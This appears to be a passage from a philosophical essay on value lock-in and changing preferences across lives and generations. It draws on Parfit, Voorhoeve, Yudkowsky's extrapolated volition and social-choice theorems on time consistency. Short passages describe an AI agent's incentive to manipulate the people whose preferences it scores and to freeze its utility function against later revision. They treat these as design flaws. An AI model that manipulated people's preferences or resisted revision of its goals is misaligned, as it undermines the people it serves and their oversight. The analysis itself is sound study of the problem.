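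Even this condition isn't sufficient. Suppose the agent can make three of one option but only one of the other, and doesn't yet know which is easy. It expects to score 1.5, because it will make three of the easy option, which has an even chance of being the right one. A reliable source is about to reveal that the right option is the hard one. After hearing this, the agent would make one of the hard option and score 1, so it avoids the news, even though the news leaves cake and death equally likely to be right. The condition therefore has to hold given any other fact the agent might learn, including which option is easy.

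Armstrong's condition is much harder to meet when the answer depends on what the agent does. Suppose the agent will ask the thirty people what they want once they have grown up. The land is marshy, so cities would give each of them a satisfaction of only 8, while wilderness would give 10 to anyone who loved it. If the agent doesn't interfere, there is a 90% chance that they will all want cities and a 10% chance that they will all want wilderness, for an expected total of 246. If it raises them to love the wilderness, the total is 300. Steering them gains 54, but it breaks the condition because it raises the chance that wilderness is the right answer from 10% to 100%.

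To satisfy the condition, designers have to define the right answer by something the agent can't influence. Yudkowsky's proposal comes close, because it defines the answer as what the people alive at T0 would want if they knew more. That depends on the minds they have at T0, which nothing the agent does later can change. But it also ties the answer to that date. If designers instead let the thirty answer for themselves, the date matters less, but the agent again has a motive to influence them.

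### Scoring preferences that the agent can change

Designers who want the thirty to answer for themselves must therefore decide which of their preferences to count. If the thirty have grown up wanting cities, the agent can build on the marsh or spend a year persuading them to love the wilderness.

- **Preferences at the start:** Building scores 240 and persuasion scores 0, so the agent builds. It would do the same if the thirty came to love the wilderness on their own after a few walks. This is U″ with a later date.
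- **Preferences at the end:** Persuasion scores 300 and building scores 240, so the agent persuades them.
- **Preferences in each year, added together:** Over ten years, building scores 2,400. Persuasion scores nothing in the first year and 300 in each of the other nine, for a total of 2,700. The agent has a reason to start early.
- **Preferences they would have had without the agent:** The agent gains nothing by persuading them, and it still respects a change of mind that would have happened anyway.

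The last option does best here, but it requires forecasting a world without the agent. Arbital points out that such a world might be a terrible guide, since in a thousand years people could have ruined their minds while trying to improve them. This rule also ignores anything people learn from the agent. If the agent proves to the thirty that the marsh will flood and they give up on cities, their new preference doesn't count, because they wouldn't have formed it without the agent.

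Requiring every action to satisfy both the earlier and the later preferences would prevent some manipulation, but it would often leave the agent with no permitted action. Here, doing nothing keeps the wilderness, so caution favors the side that wants to keep it.

Armstrong's paper also describes an "indifferent" agent, which fully pursues one utility function until an approved change and then fully pursues the next. It gains nothing by causing or preventing the change, so it could serve the three and then the thirty without trying to freeze its function. But until the change, it would ignore what the thirty will need. If the three slightly preferred stone garden walls, it would use up the only good building stone on them.

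### The procedure has a date too

Someone has to choose the procedure, and only people alive at T0 can. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He argued in his defence that programmers in this position can at least try not to take advantage of it.

Locking in a procedure for working out values may fix much less than locking in a list of aims. A thought experiment on Arbital has the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence. If they had given it their own values, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle forever. If they had asked it to find out what they would want with more knowledge and better arguments, it might have reached conclusions that we could live with. The size of this advantage depends on whether different starting procedures converge. If the Greeks' procedure and ours would reach the same values, it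 hardly matters who builds the superintelligence first. Yudkowsky allowed that different procedures might lead to different outcomes, each best by its own standard. He didn't mind as long as the result was a nice place to live, though the people living there might.

If the Greeks had looked at the result before switching the agent on, they might have cancelled it because they saw no glorious deaths. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A check could catch a programming error that might otherwise be fatal, but it would also let people at T0 reject the moral progress that the procedure was supposed to find.

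Its defenders can add that the procedure can change itself. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, though, the extrapolated wishes of people alive at T0 determine the first changes, and he guessed that these might include a bill of rights that would bind every later system "forever, even if we change our minds later". His procedure therefore permits a freeze, though it requires more thought first. He also expected direct voting to take over as people grew wiser, which would give the thirty a say of their own, but only once their votes matched what they would want on reflection.

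If actual later people can amend the procedure, the complaint about having no say is much weaker. But they could also use that power to abolish it. If each generation has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that one of the first twenty will is 64%. Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will probably end up in one. They suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

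Leaving values open to revision means locking in the power to revise them. The designers would have to do this from the beginning, because an agent that already had U′ would prefer to freeze it. One generation still decides for all the others, but it restricts them very little. The grandchildren of the thirty can tear down the cities the thirty build. The only thing no generation can do is take the same freedom from its successors. The choice of T0 also matters much less, since people on many different dates could choose this rule for the same reasons.

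The objection still partly applies to the question of who gets to vote. The rule has to specify which beings have a say and what counts as manipulating them, because otherwise a ruler could manufacture voters who approve of everything. Letting later people amend those definitions would give whoever holds power a way to choose the electorate, but forbidding amendments would make a mistake at T0 about digital minds or animals permanent.

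## Do earlier and later preferences count equally within one life?

A procedure that lets people revise their aims allows a new preference to replace an old one. Freezing the utility function keeps the old preference and ignores the new one. To choose between these approaches, we need to know whether a preference still counts after everyone has stopped holding it, and whether it counts before anyone holds it. Both questions arise when one person's desires change, and in that case there is no dispute about who will exist.

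LauraABJ, a commenter under Wei Dai's post, thought changes in one person's preferences were a far worse problem for a fixed utility function than differences between generations. A heroin addict prefers heroin to a normal life, at least during the addiction. LauraABJ's friend, a former addict, had known that he was failing out of school and slowly wasting away, but he didn't care as long as he had heroin. When mattnewport asked why the friend quit, LauraABJ listed being broke, almost dying, his mother's interference, time in an institution, and naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of heroin.

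Most people would side with the recovered man against the addict, perhaps because heroin distorted the addict's judgment. But his mother, an institution and another drug helped bring about his recovery. If force or chemistry disqualifies a new preference, his recovery is almost as suspect as his addiction. We side with him at least partly because we think his later preferences are better, and a preference utilitarian isn't supposed to judge preferences that way.

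The example also bears on desires that don't exist yet. Someone who has never tried heroin might badly want a second dose after the first, but a dealer can't use that craving to justify giving her the first. A woman of thirty who doesn't yet want a new hip should still save for one if she will need it at seventy. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, treats such prudence as a moral requirement towards one's future self. The two cases differ because the wish for a hip will arise anyway, while the dealer would create the craving. As with the prior-existence view, though, what people do now affects which desires will arise anyway.

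### Brandt's sceptic and Parfit's poet

The philosopher Richard Brandt argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that changing desires make desire satisfaction unworkable as a measure of welfare. To maximise it over a lifetime, we would have to add up a person's desires from different times, and some of these conflict over the same event. In one of his examples, a sceptic spends most of his life wanting no priest at his deathbed, then weakens when he is dying and asks for one. Calling the priest would satisfy a desire he has had for an hour but frustrate one he had for decades, so aiming to satisfy his desires doesn't settle whether to call one. Brandt preferred to measure happiness, which avoids this conflict because an enjoyment belongs to the time at which someone feels it.

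We could ignore past desires altogether, and for some of them that seems right. Brandt imagined a six-year-old boy who decides he wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Hardly anyone thinks that he is obliged to take the ride at fifty because he wanted it at six.

But ignoring past desires is hard to justify if future ones count. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) attacks the self-interest theory of rationality, which treats differences between persons as supremely important and differences between times in one life as unimportant. If the time of a desire makes no difference, a past desire should count as much as a future one. His example is someone who, when young, most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. Now he is older and no longer has the desire.

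Many desires are conditional in this way. Someone who wants ice cream this evening usually wants it only if she will still feel like it, so nothing is lost if the desire disappears by then. Similarly, if the three people in the wilderness example want the wilderness only for as long as they are there to enjoy it, their preference lapses when they die, and there is nothing left for freezing to protect. They conflict with later people only if they want the wilderness to last whether or not they are there to enjoy it.

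### The artist who becomes a banker

A change of taste causes no trouble when the person's deeper aim stays the same. In an example from Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, a woman who cares only about pleasure plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but by then she prefers steak. She should have the steak, because she still wants to enjoy the dinner. Voorhoeve calls preferences "limited" if they rank situations while the person's tastes and values stay fixed, and "extended" if they also rank the tastes and values themselves. Voorhoeve thinks extended preferences matter a great deal, because someone committed to a cause or a friend also wants to keep caring about it. Choosing between earlier and later preferences becomes difficult when a person's extended preferences change.

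Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and would come to love banking if he did. Voorhoeve assigns a value of 1 to the best outcome by Paul's present standard, being a successful artist, and 0 to the worst, being a struggling artist with a banker's preferences. Paul values his present life at 0.8, meaning he would be indifferent between keeping it and a lottery with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. He values life as a contented banker at only 0.3, but would value it at 1 if he became that banker.

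There are two obvious ways to measure his welfare.

- **By the preferences he has in each situation:** Banking beats art by 1 to 0.8, so the change improves his life. Anything that helps him stay an artist is worth less to him than something that turns him into a banker. This is DanielLC's shortcut within one life.
- **By the preferences he has now:** Art beats banking by 0.8 to 0.3. But if he becomes a banker anyway, this measure implies that turning him back would improve his life, although he now thinks it couldn't be better. It judges him by values he no longer holds, as U″ would.

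Voorhoeve assumes that Paul's preferences are the ones he would have after calm, fully informed deliberation, and that nobody coerces or deceives him into changing them. So extrapolating what Paul would want on reflection doesn't remove the dilemma, because Paul the artist and Paul the banker have both already reflected.

A compromise that averages his preferences, weighting each set by how long he holds it, has both faults. If he has been an artist for thirty years and then a banker for ten, his artistic preferences still get three-quarters of the weight. Evening classes to revive his taste for art could then count as improving his welfare, even though he sees no value in them.

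Voorhoeve proposes measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure, family and friends, and success in one's main endeavours, instead of by preferences. The list would also include conditions that help people keep or develop the values they want. It would be a sensible guide for a government comparing many citizens' lives. It is less helpful to an agent choosing between the wilderness (P) and the cities (Q), since both could provide everything on the list.

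### The young Russian

Parfit's best-known case of changing ideals is about a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her. He says that if he loses his ideals, "I want you to think that I cease to exist" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises*, 2016).

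In middle age he asks her to revoke the document, and she refuses. Parfit thinks her refusal is reasonable, because she made her promise to the young man and only he could release her from it. This fits Parfit's view that being the same person consists in psychological and physical continuity and can be a matter of degree. Parfit (1973) had already argued in *Later selves and moral principles* that weak connections between an earlier and a later self can reduce the force of past commitments.

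*Parfit and the Russians* (1989), an article in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, replies that the case is more complex than Parfit allows and that living by his view might be much harder than he suggests. One complication is that if the middle-aged man is the same person as the young one, he should be able to release his wife from a promise she made to him. If he is a different person, there is a reason to hold her to the promise, but the young man has then given away land that was somebody else's inheritance, which undermines his right to ask for the promise.

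We also sympathize with his wife in large part because her refusal helps the peasants. We can test this with a reversed case, in which a young landowner fears becoming a socialist and makes his wife promise never to let him give the estate away. When he does become a socialist, she refuses to let him, and the peasants stay poor. Anyone who approves of the first refusal but not the second is judging mainly by the two causes and giving little weight to which preference came first. I think most people would react this way, so the Russian case is weak evidence that earlier preferences should govern later ones.

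It does show why a freeze can appeal to someone who isn't selfish. The young man expects his later self to know all the facts and still choose badly, so waiting for more information wouldn't reassure him. But he leaves himself a safeguard that U″ lacks, perhaps without meaning to, because his wife can break her promise if, for instance, the peasants turn out not to want the land.

The economic historian Robert Fogel protected his ideals in a milder way. Overcoming Bias' *Future Self Paternalism* quotes his account of leaving college with two job offers, from his father's meat-packing business and a left-wing youth organisation. His father argued that Fogel could use the higher wage to pay several people to do the activism. Fogel turned him down because he suspected that the job would weaken his commitment. He worked as an activist from 1948 to 1956 and then did something else, which he was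 free to do because declining his father's offer had not bound his later choices.

### Four ways to count the Russian's desires

Suppose the Russian is a socialist for ten years and a contented landowner for the next thirty, and that the land will change hands in the second period. The young man assigns a value of 10 to giving away all the land, 7 to giving away half, and 0 to keeping it. The older man assigns the same options values of 0, 4 and 6. The table leaves out the peasants' interests to show what his own desires imply.

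| Which desires count | Give it all | Give half | Keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present ones only, when he is young | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Present ones only, when he is older | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Each desire about its own time | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| All of them equally | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Weighted by how long he holds them | 2.5 | 4.75 | 4.5 |

The usual assumption is that only present desires count. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, describes standard decision theory as requiring an agent to evaluate its options from the perspective of the time of decision. Under this assumption, the young man will give everything away and the older man will try to take it back. U′ behaves this way, and the young man has the same reason to precommit that Strotz described.

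The second approach uses a distinction from the philosopher R. M. Hare. A now-for-now preference is one a person has now about the present, and a then-for-then preference is one he will have later about that later time. The young man's wish about the estate is now-for-then, because he has it now but it concerns a later time. If we count only the other two kinds, each self decides for his own period and the older man keeps the land.

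This is a natural rule for meals and holidays, but it has trouble with larger aims. It gives no weight to the novelist's wish for readers after her death, since she won't be alive to have a then-for-then preference about it. It also can't easily handle a wish about the shape of a whole life. Paul wants a life devoted to art, not merely to paint on the days when he feels like it, and the rule can't match that wish to any single date.

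Counting all the young Russian's desires equally, whenever he has them, favours giving half. Parfit pressed this temporal neutrality on the self-interest theorist, and Krister Bykvist, in his work on the moral relevance of past preferences, considers whether it should extend to them. The boy's roller-coaster ride is an obvious problem for this approach. We can reduce the problem by excluding desires that are conditional on the person still having them later, or that rest on a child's ignorance, but neither exclusion applies to the young Russian's desire.

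The result also depends on the common scale. If we give each self's best outcome a value of 1, as Voorhoeve does, the young man's stronger feelings no longer count for more. Giving everything away then ties with keeping everything, although giving away half is still better than either.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a more flexible version in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), where a person decides by a weighted sum of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Giving half wins if the young man has between about 22% and 57% of the total weight. Below that range the older man keeps the land, and above it the peasants get all of it. If the weights are proportional to the number of years, the young man has 25%, so giving half wins narrowly. If the older man lives ten years longer, the young man's share falls to 20% and the older man keeps the estate. It seems odd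 that a longer old age should change what the young man ought to do, though a preference utilitarian may reply that a preference counts for more if it is held for more years.

The weights could instead follow psychological closeness, which fits Parfit's account of identity. But closeness depends on which self is choosing. If each self gives his own preferences 80% of the weight and the other's 20%, the young man will choose to give everything away and the older man will choose to keep it all. The young man then has a reason to bind his older self again.

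### Is a later self a slave or a friend?

In comments on another of Wei Dai's posts, he and Robin Hanson argued about binding one's future self. Hanson thought a conflict between one person's preferences at different times was unfortunate but no more irrational than a conflict between two people. Wei Dai replied that if people could easily bind their future selves, and had no direct preference against it, it would be irrational to let those selves have different preferences. Hanson answered that a slave owner would also want to mould a slave to share his preferences exactly if he could easily do it, and asked, "But should you treat your future selves as your slaves?"

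One reply in the discussion was that the same form of argument would give you a reason to neglect your future self, which is absurd, because an owner would also want to keep a slave from dying of neglect. A comparison with a friend works better. If you could easily mould a friend to share your preferences, you might well decline, and nobody would call you irrational. Perhaps the cases differ because moulding a friend hurts him by the preferences he already has, whereas your future self has none yet. But Hanson gives weight to the preferences of people who don't exist, so he can consistently reject this answer.

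Wei Dai also argued that concern for one's future self couldn't justify leaving the conflict in place, because there should be some compromise preferences that would make both selves better off if they bound them both.

This is plausible for some conflicts. *On Defecting On Yourself* describes the psychologist George Ainslie's theory that addiction is a prisoner's dilemma played by one person at different times. Each day's self gains by giving in, but all of them do better if they all abstain. On this theory, a drinker ends up either swearing off alcohol for good or always giving in, so a rule that binds every day's self can help them all. LauraABJ's friend was in a different position while addicted, because he no longer cared about the long-run damage.

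The Russian's selves have no shared aim of this kind. Without a binding document, the older man keeps the land, which is worth 6 to him and 0 to the young man. Giving half away is worth only 4 to the older man, so the young man has to offer something else for both to gain. Suppose that saving money would leave the young man worse off by 2 and the older man better off by 3. If he saves and they give half the land away, the young man gets 5 and the older man 7, so both do better. They need a binding arrangement because the older man will already have the savings when the time comes to give up the land.

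As with the three and the thirty, if the young man can bind his older self without his agreement, he has no selfish reason to bargain, because he then gets 10 instead of 5. But if he cares equally about both selves, he should still choose the compromise, since it is worth 12 in total and binding his older self is worth 10.

A person's earlier and later selves can also take turns. In a comment on Wei Dai's 2010 post, Blueberry suggested this for machines that stimulate pleasure directly. Someone could use one for a year, with their brain set to disable it for the following year. This would give both the pleasure-seeker and the person with other plans a share of the same life, but it wouldn't work for the Russian's estate, which he can give away only once.

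### From one life to many generations

The four approaches have close counterparts for populations. Counting present desires corresponds to U′. Counting each desire about the time when it is held corresponds to giving each generation authority over its own period. Counting all desires equally gives the same result as U if the same people will exist whatever the agent does. Letting the young Russian decide everything corresponds to U″.

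The reasons for binding a later self apply less well to a freeze. When a young woman gives up holidays to pay into a pension, she later receives the pension, which can compensate her for the sacrifice. After a freeze, the thirty bear the loss and the three get the gain, so the thirty receive no compensation.

Parfit (1986), in *Comments*, doubts that this contrast is so sharp. On his view of personal identity, compensating one part of a life with benefits in another is as problematic as compensating one person with benefits to somebody else. If he is right, the older Russian has a stronger complaint than we thought, which makes it harder to justify binding one's own later self but no easier to justify binding other people.

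A person can also identify with her future self. She expects to remember today's choice and live with it, and she may think of the later life as hers even if her tastes change. We let people marry, take out mortgages and join monasteries largely because they will bear the loss of freedom themselves. But the thirty haven't agreed to anything, and they needn't see the three as earlier versions of themselves.

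The middle-aged Russian has considered his old ideals and rejected them, which is a good reason for him to stop acting on them. The three die still wanting the wilderness, which strengthens their claim by comparison. People feel bound by a dead relative's wishes for a similar reason, even when the law leaves them free to ignore those wishes. An unconditional preference may therefore have a stronger claim after its holder's death than after a change of mind.

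But this can at most keep the three people's 30 points in the sum after they die. Freezing also requires that the thirty people's 300 points count only as far as the three care about them. The woman saving for a new hip would reject that even within her own life, because she gives weight to a desire she doesn't have yet. The thirty will exist and want cities under either P or Q, so their desires are like her future desire for the hip, and unlike the craving that a dealer creates.

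## Can equal say across time be combined with consistent choice?

If later preferences count in their own right, an agent has to keep weighing them against earlier ones as people are born and die. U′ is meant to do this by giving everyone alive an equal say at each date, but an agent that follows it ends up reversing its own decisions. Economists who study collective choice have asked whether any fair way of combining preferences avoids such reversals.

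They start from a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and that the group respects unanimity, meaning that it finds one option at least as good as another whenever every member does. Harsanyi showed that the group must then maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

If two histories are equally good for every member, they are equally good for the group, so the group's score can depend only on its members' utilities. Now suppose a fair coin decides between two histories. Each member's expected utility is halfway between her utilities for the two, and the group's expected score must be halfway between its two scores. Only a weighted sum, plus a possible constant, always preserves halfway points in this way. Unanimity also rules out negative weights.

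The theorem doesn't specify the weights or who belongs to the group. U, U′ and U″ are all weighted sums with a weight of 1 for some people and 0 for the rest. The theorem also applies to one decision at a time, so a group could satisfy it today with one set of weights and next year with another.

### A wood with two owners

Suppose a sister and brother own a wood. If they cut it down in year 1, each gets 10 units of benefit, and if they wait until year 2, each gets 14. They differ only in patience. For each year of delay, the sister multiplies a benefit by a discount factor of 0.9 and the brother by 0.5. They decide by adding their utilities with equal weights.

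| | Fell in year 1 | Fell in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged in year 0** | | |
| Sister | 9 | 11.34 |
| Brother | 5 | 3.5 |
| Equal weights | 7 | 7.42 |
| **Judged in year 1** | | |
| Sister | 10 | 12.6 |
| Brother | 10 | 7 |
| Equal weights | 10 | 9.8 |

In year 0 the pair weight years 0, 1 and 2 at 1, 0.7 and 0.53, so they plan to wait, but a year later they decide to fell the wood. On both dates the sister prefers to wait and the brother prefers to fell the wood early. Their joint decision changes because the amounts they stand to gain or lose change. In year 0 her gain from waiting is larger than his loss (2.34 against 1.5), but in year 1 it is smaller (2.6 against 3).

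They could keep to the first plan by changing their weights. The required share for each person is

**share in year t = starting weight × (discount factor)ᵗ, divided by the total of this for everyone.**

After one year the sister needs 64% of the weight, and waiting then wins by 10.6 to 10. She needs 76% after two years, 95% after five, and 99.7% after ten. The pair therefore can't keep equal weights every year and also have a plan that they will follow.

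### Jackson and Yariv's impossibility result

The same problem arises with methods other than adding up utilities. In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), Jackson and Yariv considered groups whose members share one stream of consumption and each discount at a constant rate, but not all at the same rate. They found that if such a group respects unanimity and has a time-consistent collective utility function, that function follows the preferences of a single member, or of several members with identical preferences. The published version (2015) likewise concludes that every method that respects unanimity and has no dictator must be time inconsistent.

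We can see why in the case of the wood. For the pair to act like one person with a constant discount factor, the weight on year 2 has to be the square of the weight on year 1. The square of 0.7 is 0.49, but the pair's weight on year 2 is 0.53. If the sister's share is *s*, the gap is

**s × (1 − s) × (0.9 − 0.5)².**

With equal shares this comes to 0.04. It disappears only if one of them has all the weight or if they are equally patient.

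The gap always has the same sign, so such groups are always impatient about the present and more patient about later years. Jackson and Yariv show that if discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group weights the years at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Psychologists use this curve to describe people who keep putting off saving. Someone who saw only what happened to the wood might think it had a single owner with little self-control.

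Voting doesn't help. Suppose a cousin with a discount factor of 0.7 becomes a third owner, and the three vote on how to cut the wood.

| | 100 now | 50 now and 100 in year 2 | 144 in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother (0.5) | 100 | 75 | 72 |
| Cousin (0.7) | 100 | 99 | 100.8 |
| Sister (0.9) | 100 | 131 | 129.6 |

The first option beats the second by two votes to one, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The cousin loses the vote between the second and third options, so having the middle discount factor does not let him decide every vote. Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles are hard to avoid under any voting rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator.

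### Giving up the same rule at every date

Millner and Heal reply that the impossibility depends on Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency, which combines two other properties, time invariance and stationarity. Time invariance means ranking future prospects in the same way at every date. Stationarity means that, at a single date, your ranking of two options stays the same if you postpone both by the same amount of time.

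The owners of the wood violate stationarity from the start. In year 0 they prefer 10 at once to 14 a year later, which they value at 9.8, but they also prefer 14 in year 2 to 10 in year 1. As Millner and Heal explain, any two of the three properties (time consistency, time invariance and stationarity) imply the third. A group that isn't stationary therefore has to give up time consistency or time invariance, but it can choose which. If it gives up time invariance and adjusts the weights by the formula above, it is time consistent and nobody is a dictator.

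Wei Ma's 2023 correction to Millner and Heal's article shows that these weights are sufficient for consistency but necessary only under a further assumption, such as that all the group's members discount at different rates. The sister and brother do discount at different rates, so they need these weights to choose consistently.

The adjustment looks unfair to the brother, whose share falls to 0.3% in ten years. Millner and Heal point out that the same choices can also be described as giving both siblings a weight of one half forever, if we measure each person's utility over the whole period, discounted back to year 0. On this description, the brother had as much influence as his sister but used most of it on the early years. His preferences about the future fit either description, so we can't use them to decide which is right. He could still object that in year 10 he cares about that year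 as much as she does.

Millner and Heal imagine 60-year-old twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune from a cousin, which a planner splits equally between them. Ada is impatient and spends her share quickly, while Bertha saves. If a time-invariant planner returned ten years later, she would see two women with equal claims but unequal savings, and would take money from Bertha to give to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair and to want the planner to stick to the original division.

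Laboratory evidence is less clear. In experiments by Jackson and Yariv, people chose payment streams on behalf of others whose discount factors differed. Three quarters of these planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But as Millner and Heal point out, each planner made one-off choices between fixed streams and never had the chance to overturn an earlier decision. The experiments are therefore good evidence against stationarity but provide little evidence about whether planners would reverse their decisions.

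### What a planner has to remember

The time-invariant planner treats Bertha badly because she ignores what happened before she came back. Stéphane Zuber asked in a 2011 paper whether a group that combines its members' preferences can ignore the past. He let each member have a separate stream of consumption. As Jackson and Yariv summarise his result, a planner can combine the members' preferences in a stationary and consistent way only if they all have the same discount factor. Otherwise, she has to give up one of these properties, and to avoid reversals, she has to keep track of something about the past. The owners of the wood only need to remember how many years ago they made the plan.

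Still, a planner doesn't have to know how well everyone used to live. Blackorby and colleagues consider a condition they call independence of the utilities of the dead, which says that if some people's lives are over, and were the same under both options, how good those lives were shouldn't affect the choice. Together with continuity, impartiality between people and respect for unanimity, this condition implies that we should rank options by adding up people's lifetime utilities, perhaps after rescaling them all in the same way. A sum meets the condition because a life that is the same under both options adds the same amount to each.

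For a preference utilitarian, though, events after someone's death can still change their utility. The three who want a permanent wilderness (P) get less of what they want if later people build cities (Q), so their utilities differ between the two options. An agent that counts everyone in the history has to remember what the dead wanted, even if it can forget how happy they were.

### From Ada and Bertha to the thirty

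U″ resembles the planner who sticks to the original division, and U′ resembles the one who starts afresh every ten years. So the twins' case might seem to support freezing.

It supports freezing only if everyone affected was there at the start. The date of the inheritance is a natural starting point because both sisters were alive then and each received half. At T0, the thirty later people count only as far as the three present people care about them. U″ therefore makes one date's population a dictator over all the others, although it isn't dictatorial in Jackson and Yariv's sense, since it counts everyone alive at T0.

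Millner and Heal's second example is closer to the wilderness example. A nation finds enough oil to last for generations and must decide how fast to extract it. Some citizens care a great deal about later generations, and others care little. In practice, the people alive at each date will probably compromise between their own opinions. Their decisions will be time invariant if the mix of opinions is stable. Later generations may also overturn earlier plans. Millner and Heal describe this outcome as likely but don't claim that it is right.

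One proposed ethical standard is to add up the lifetime utilities of everyone born at any time. This is time consistent, and it gives people who aren't yet born a weight that doesn't depend on anyone's sympathy. Its drawback is that the living have to set aside their own opinions about how much later people should count.

Equal say is therefore compatible with consistent choice if it means that each person has the same weight in a single sum over the whole history, as in U. Reversals generally come from redividing the weight at each date, either among whoever is alive or among the same people as their stakes change. The earlier objections to U, such as its reward for creating people who are easy to please, are about which people will exist. The theorems in this section take the population as given, so they can't resolve those objections.

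### The weight of the present in private choices

Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The Social Discount Rate*, criticise the standard practice of using the market interest rate to evaluate public investments. Economists defend the practice as respect for private preferences, but Caplin and Leahy argue that this defence "rests on faith, not on logic". Market choices show only what people want at the time they choose. People's later selves, like later generations, take no part in today's markets. Caplin and Leahy conclude that, in a society with one representative person in each generation, public policy should be more patient than that person.

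In a simple case, a woman lives through years 0, 1 and 2 and halves the value of a benefit for each year of delay. The table shows how the weight given to each year's benefits depends on which of her selves' preferences we count.

| Preferences counted | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those she has in year 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Those of all three years, if she never cares about the past | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
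| Those of all three years, if she also halves benefits for each year in the past | 1.75 | 2 | 1.75 |

Her plan in year 0 matches her preferences across all three years only if her later selves value the past more than the present. In year 2, she would have to value a pleasure from year 0 four times as much as an equal pleasure in year 2. Bostrom (2000) discusses an argument of this kind in a mailing-list message, *Re: Market failure to sufficiently weigh the future*, and finds it plausible that people have no such tendency. If so, letting people decide at each moment by their preferences at that moment satisfies fewer preferences in total than a planner could satisfy by subsidising saving.

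In the last row of the table, the middle of her life gets the most weight, which is odd for a rule that is supposed to treat all times alike. This happens because year 1 is close to both of the other years, so more of her selves care about what happens then. Bostrom noticed this consequence too.

The same method of counting can reward people for creating supporters. Bostrom imagines a very rich man who creates many people whose only wish is that he gets what he wants. Suppose he values your spaceship at 10 and you value it at 50. If he creates 41 people who each value his success at 1, he wins by 51 to 50. Bostrom finds this absurd and concludes that nobody has a general right to create people with whatever preferences they like.

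We could avoid both problems by counting only people's preferences about their own lives, much as Millner and Heal's ethical standard for the oil does. But we would then ignore the three people's wish for the wilderness to outlast them, which is part of what makes freezing attractive.

### Dictatorship of the present

An agent that plans for an unlimited future may also have to compare infinite sums. If there are infinitely many generations, total utility is infinite whether each generation has a utility of 1 or 2, so the totals can't rank these two histories. The economist Tjalling Koopmans argued that no satisfactory ranking of all such histories can treat every generation equally. Many economists took this as a reason to discount later generations.

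Graciela Chichilnisky objected in 1996 that discounting amounts to a dictatorship of the present. Once one history is ahead of another by a given amount, there is a date after which nothing that happens to later generations can change the ranking. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9 a year. Everything after the first 22 years is then worth less than 1 in total, so a history that leads by 1 in discounted utility at that point ranks higher even if it makes everyone afterwards as badly off as possible.

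A rule could have the opposite fault and ignore every generation up to any given date, which would be a dictatorship of the future. Chichilnisky proposed "sustainable preferences", which avoid both faults. One example adds to the discounted sum an amount that depends on the level utility approaches in the very long run. Both the generations of any one century and the endless future after them can then affect the result.

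Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, consider whether we can add up everyone's utility. They assume that the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and that each person's utility lies between fixed limits. The expected total is then finite too, and an agent can maximise it without discounting anyone just because they live later.

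The resulting rule is called extinction discounting. If there is a 1% chance each year that humanity will die out, someone who would be born in a century gets a weight of 0.37, because there is a 37% chance that humanity will survive that long. If she exists, she counts as much as anyone else. If the risk is constant, the agent's ranking also stays the same as time passes. With a 1% annual risk and the present rate of about 132 million births a year, the expected number of future births is 13.2 billion.

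The assumption that the expected population is finite is mild for people who think some risk of extinction will always remain, but it could fail if a powerful agent made civilisation permanently safe. Chichilnisky and colleagues also accept that extinction discounting may count as a dictatorship of the present, and discuss a refinement that meets the definition of sustainable preferences.

### When every generation agrees

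Extinction discounting does not address disagreement among people about how much the future matters. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, return to that disagreement and add later generations. They require the planner to have a constant discount factor, which rules out reversals, and to give positive weight to every person in every generation. They change only the unanimity condition. Jackson and Yariv's planner must follow the members of one group whenever they all agree, while Feng and Ke's must follow a shared preference only if everyone in the present generation and all later ones holds it.

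This makes a large difference if the living are selfish. Suppose they would all ruin the environment to consume more now. A planner who must follow the living whenever they all agree has to let them, as she would under Marglin's view of democracy. Under Feng and Ke's condition, she may refuse because later people would object.

In their model, each person lives for one period, cares about what happens during and after it, and has one child with the same tastes and discounting. We can adapt the wood example to this model by supposing the sister, the brother, and their children and grandchildren each live for one year. The following weights give the planner a constant discount factor of 0.8.

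| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners in year 0, weight 0.5 each | 1 | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| Owners in year 1, weight 0.05 each | – | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Owners in year 2, weight 0.02 each | – | – | 0.04 |
| **Total** | **1** | **0.8** | **0.64** |

The totals are now 1, 0.8 and the square of 0.8, so the planner will wait to fell the wood and won't change her mind. The later owners care more about their own years than the first pair do, which corrects the first pair's bias towards the present.

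Feng and Ke prove that when everyone discounts at a constant rate and has the same tastes, the planner can use any discount factor above the least patient person's, which is 0.5 here. When tastes differ and the planner looks far enough ahead, this lower limit generally rises to the most patient person's discount factor.

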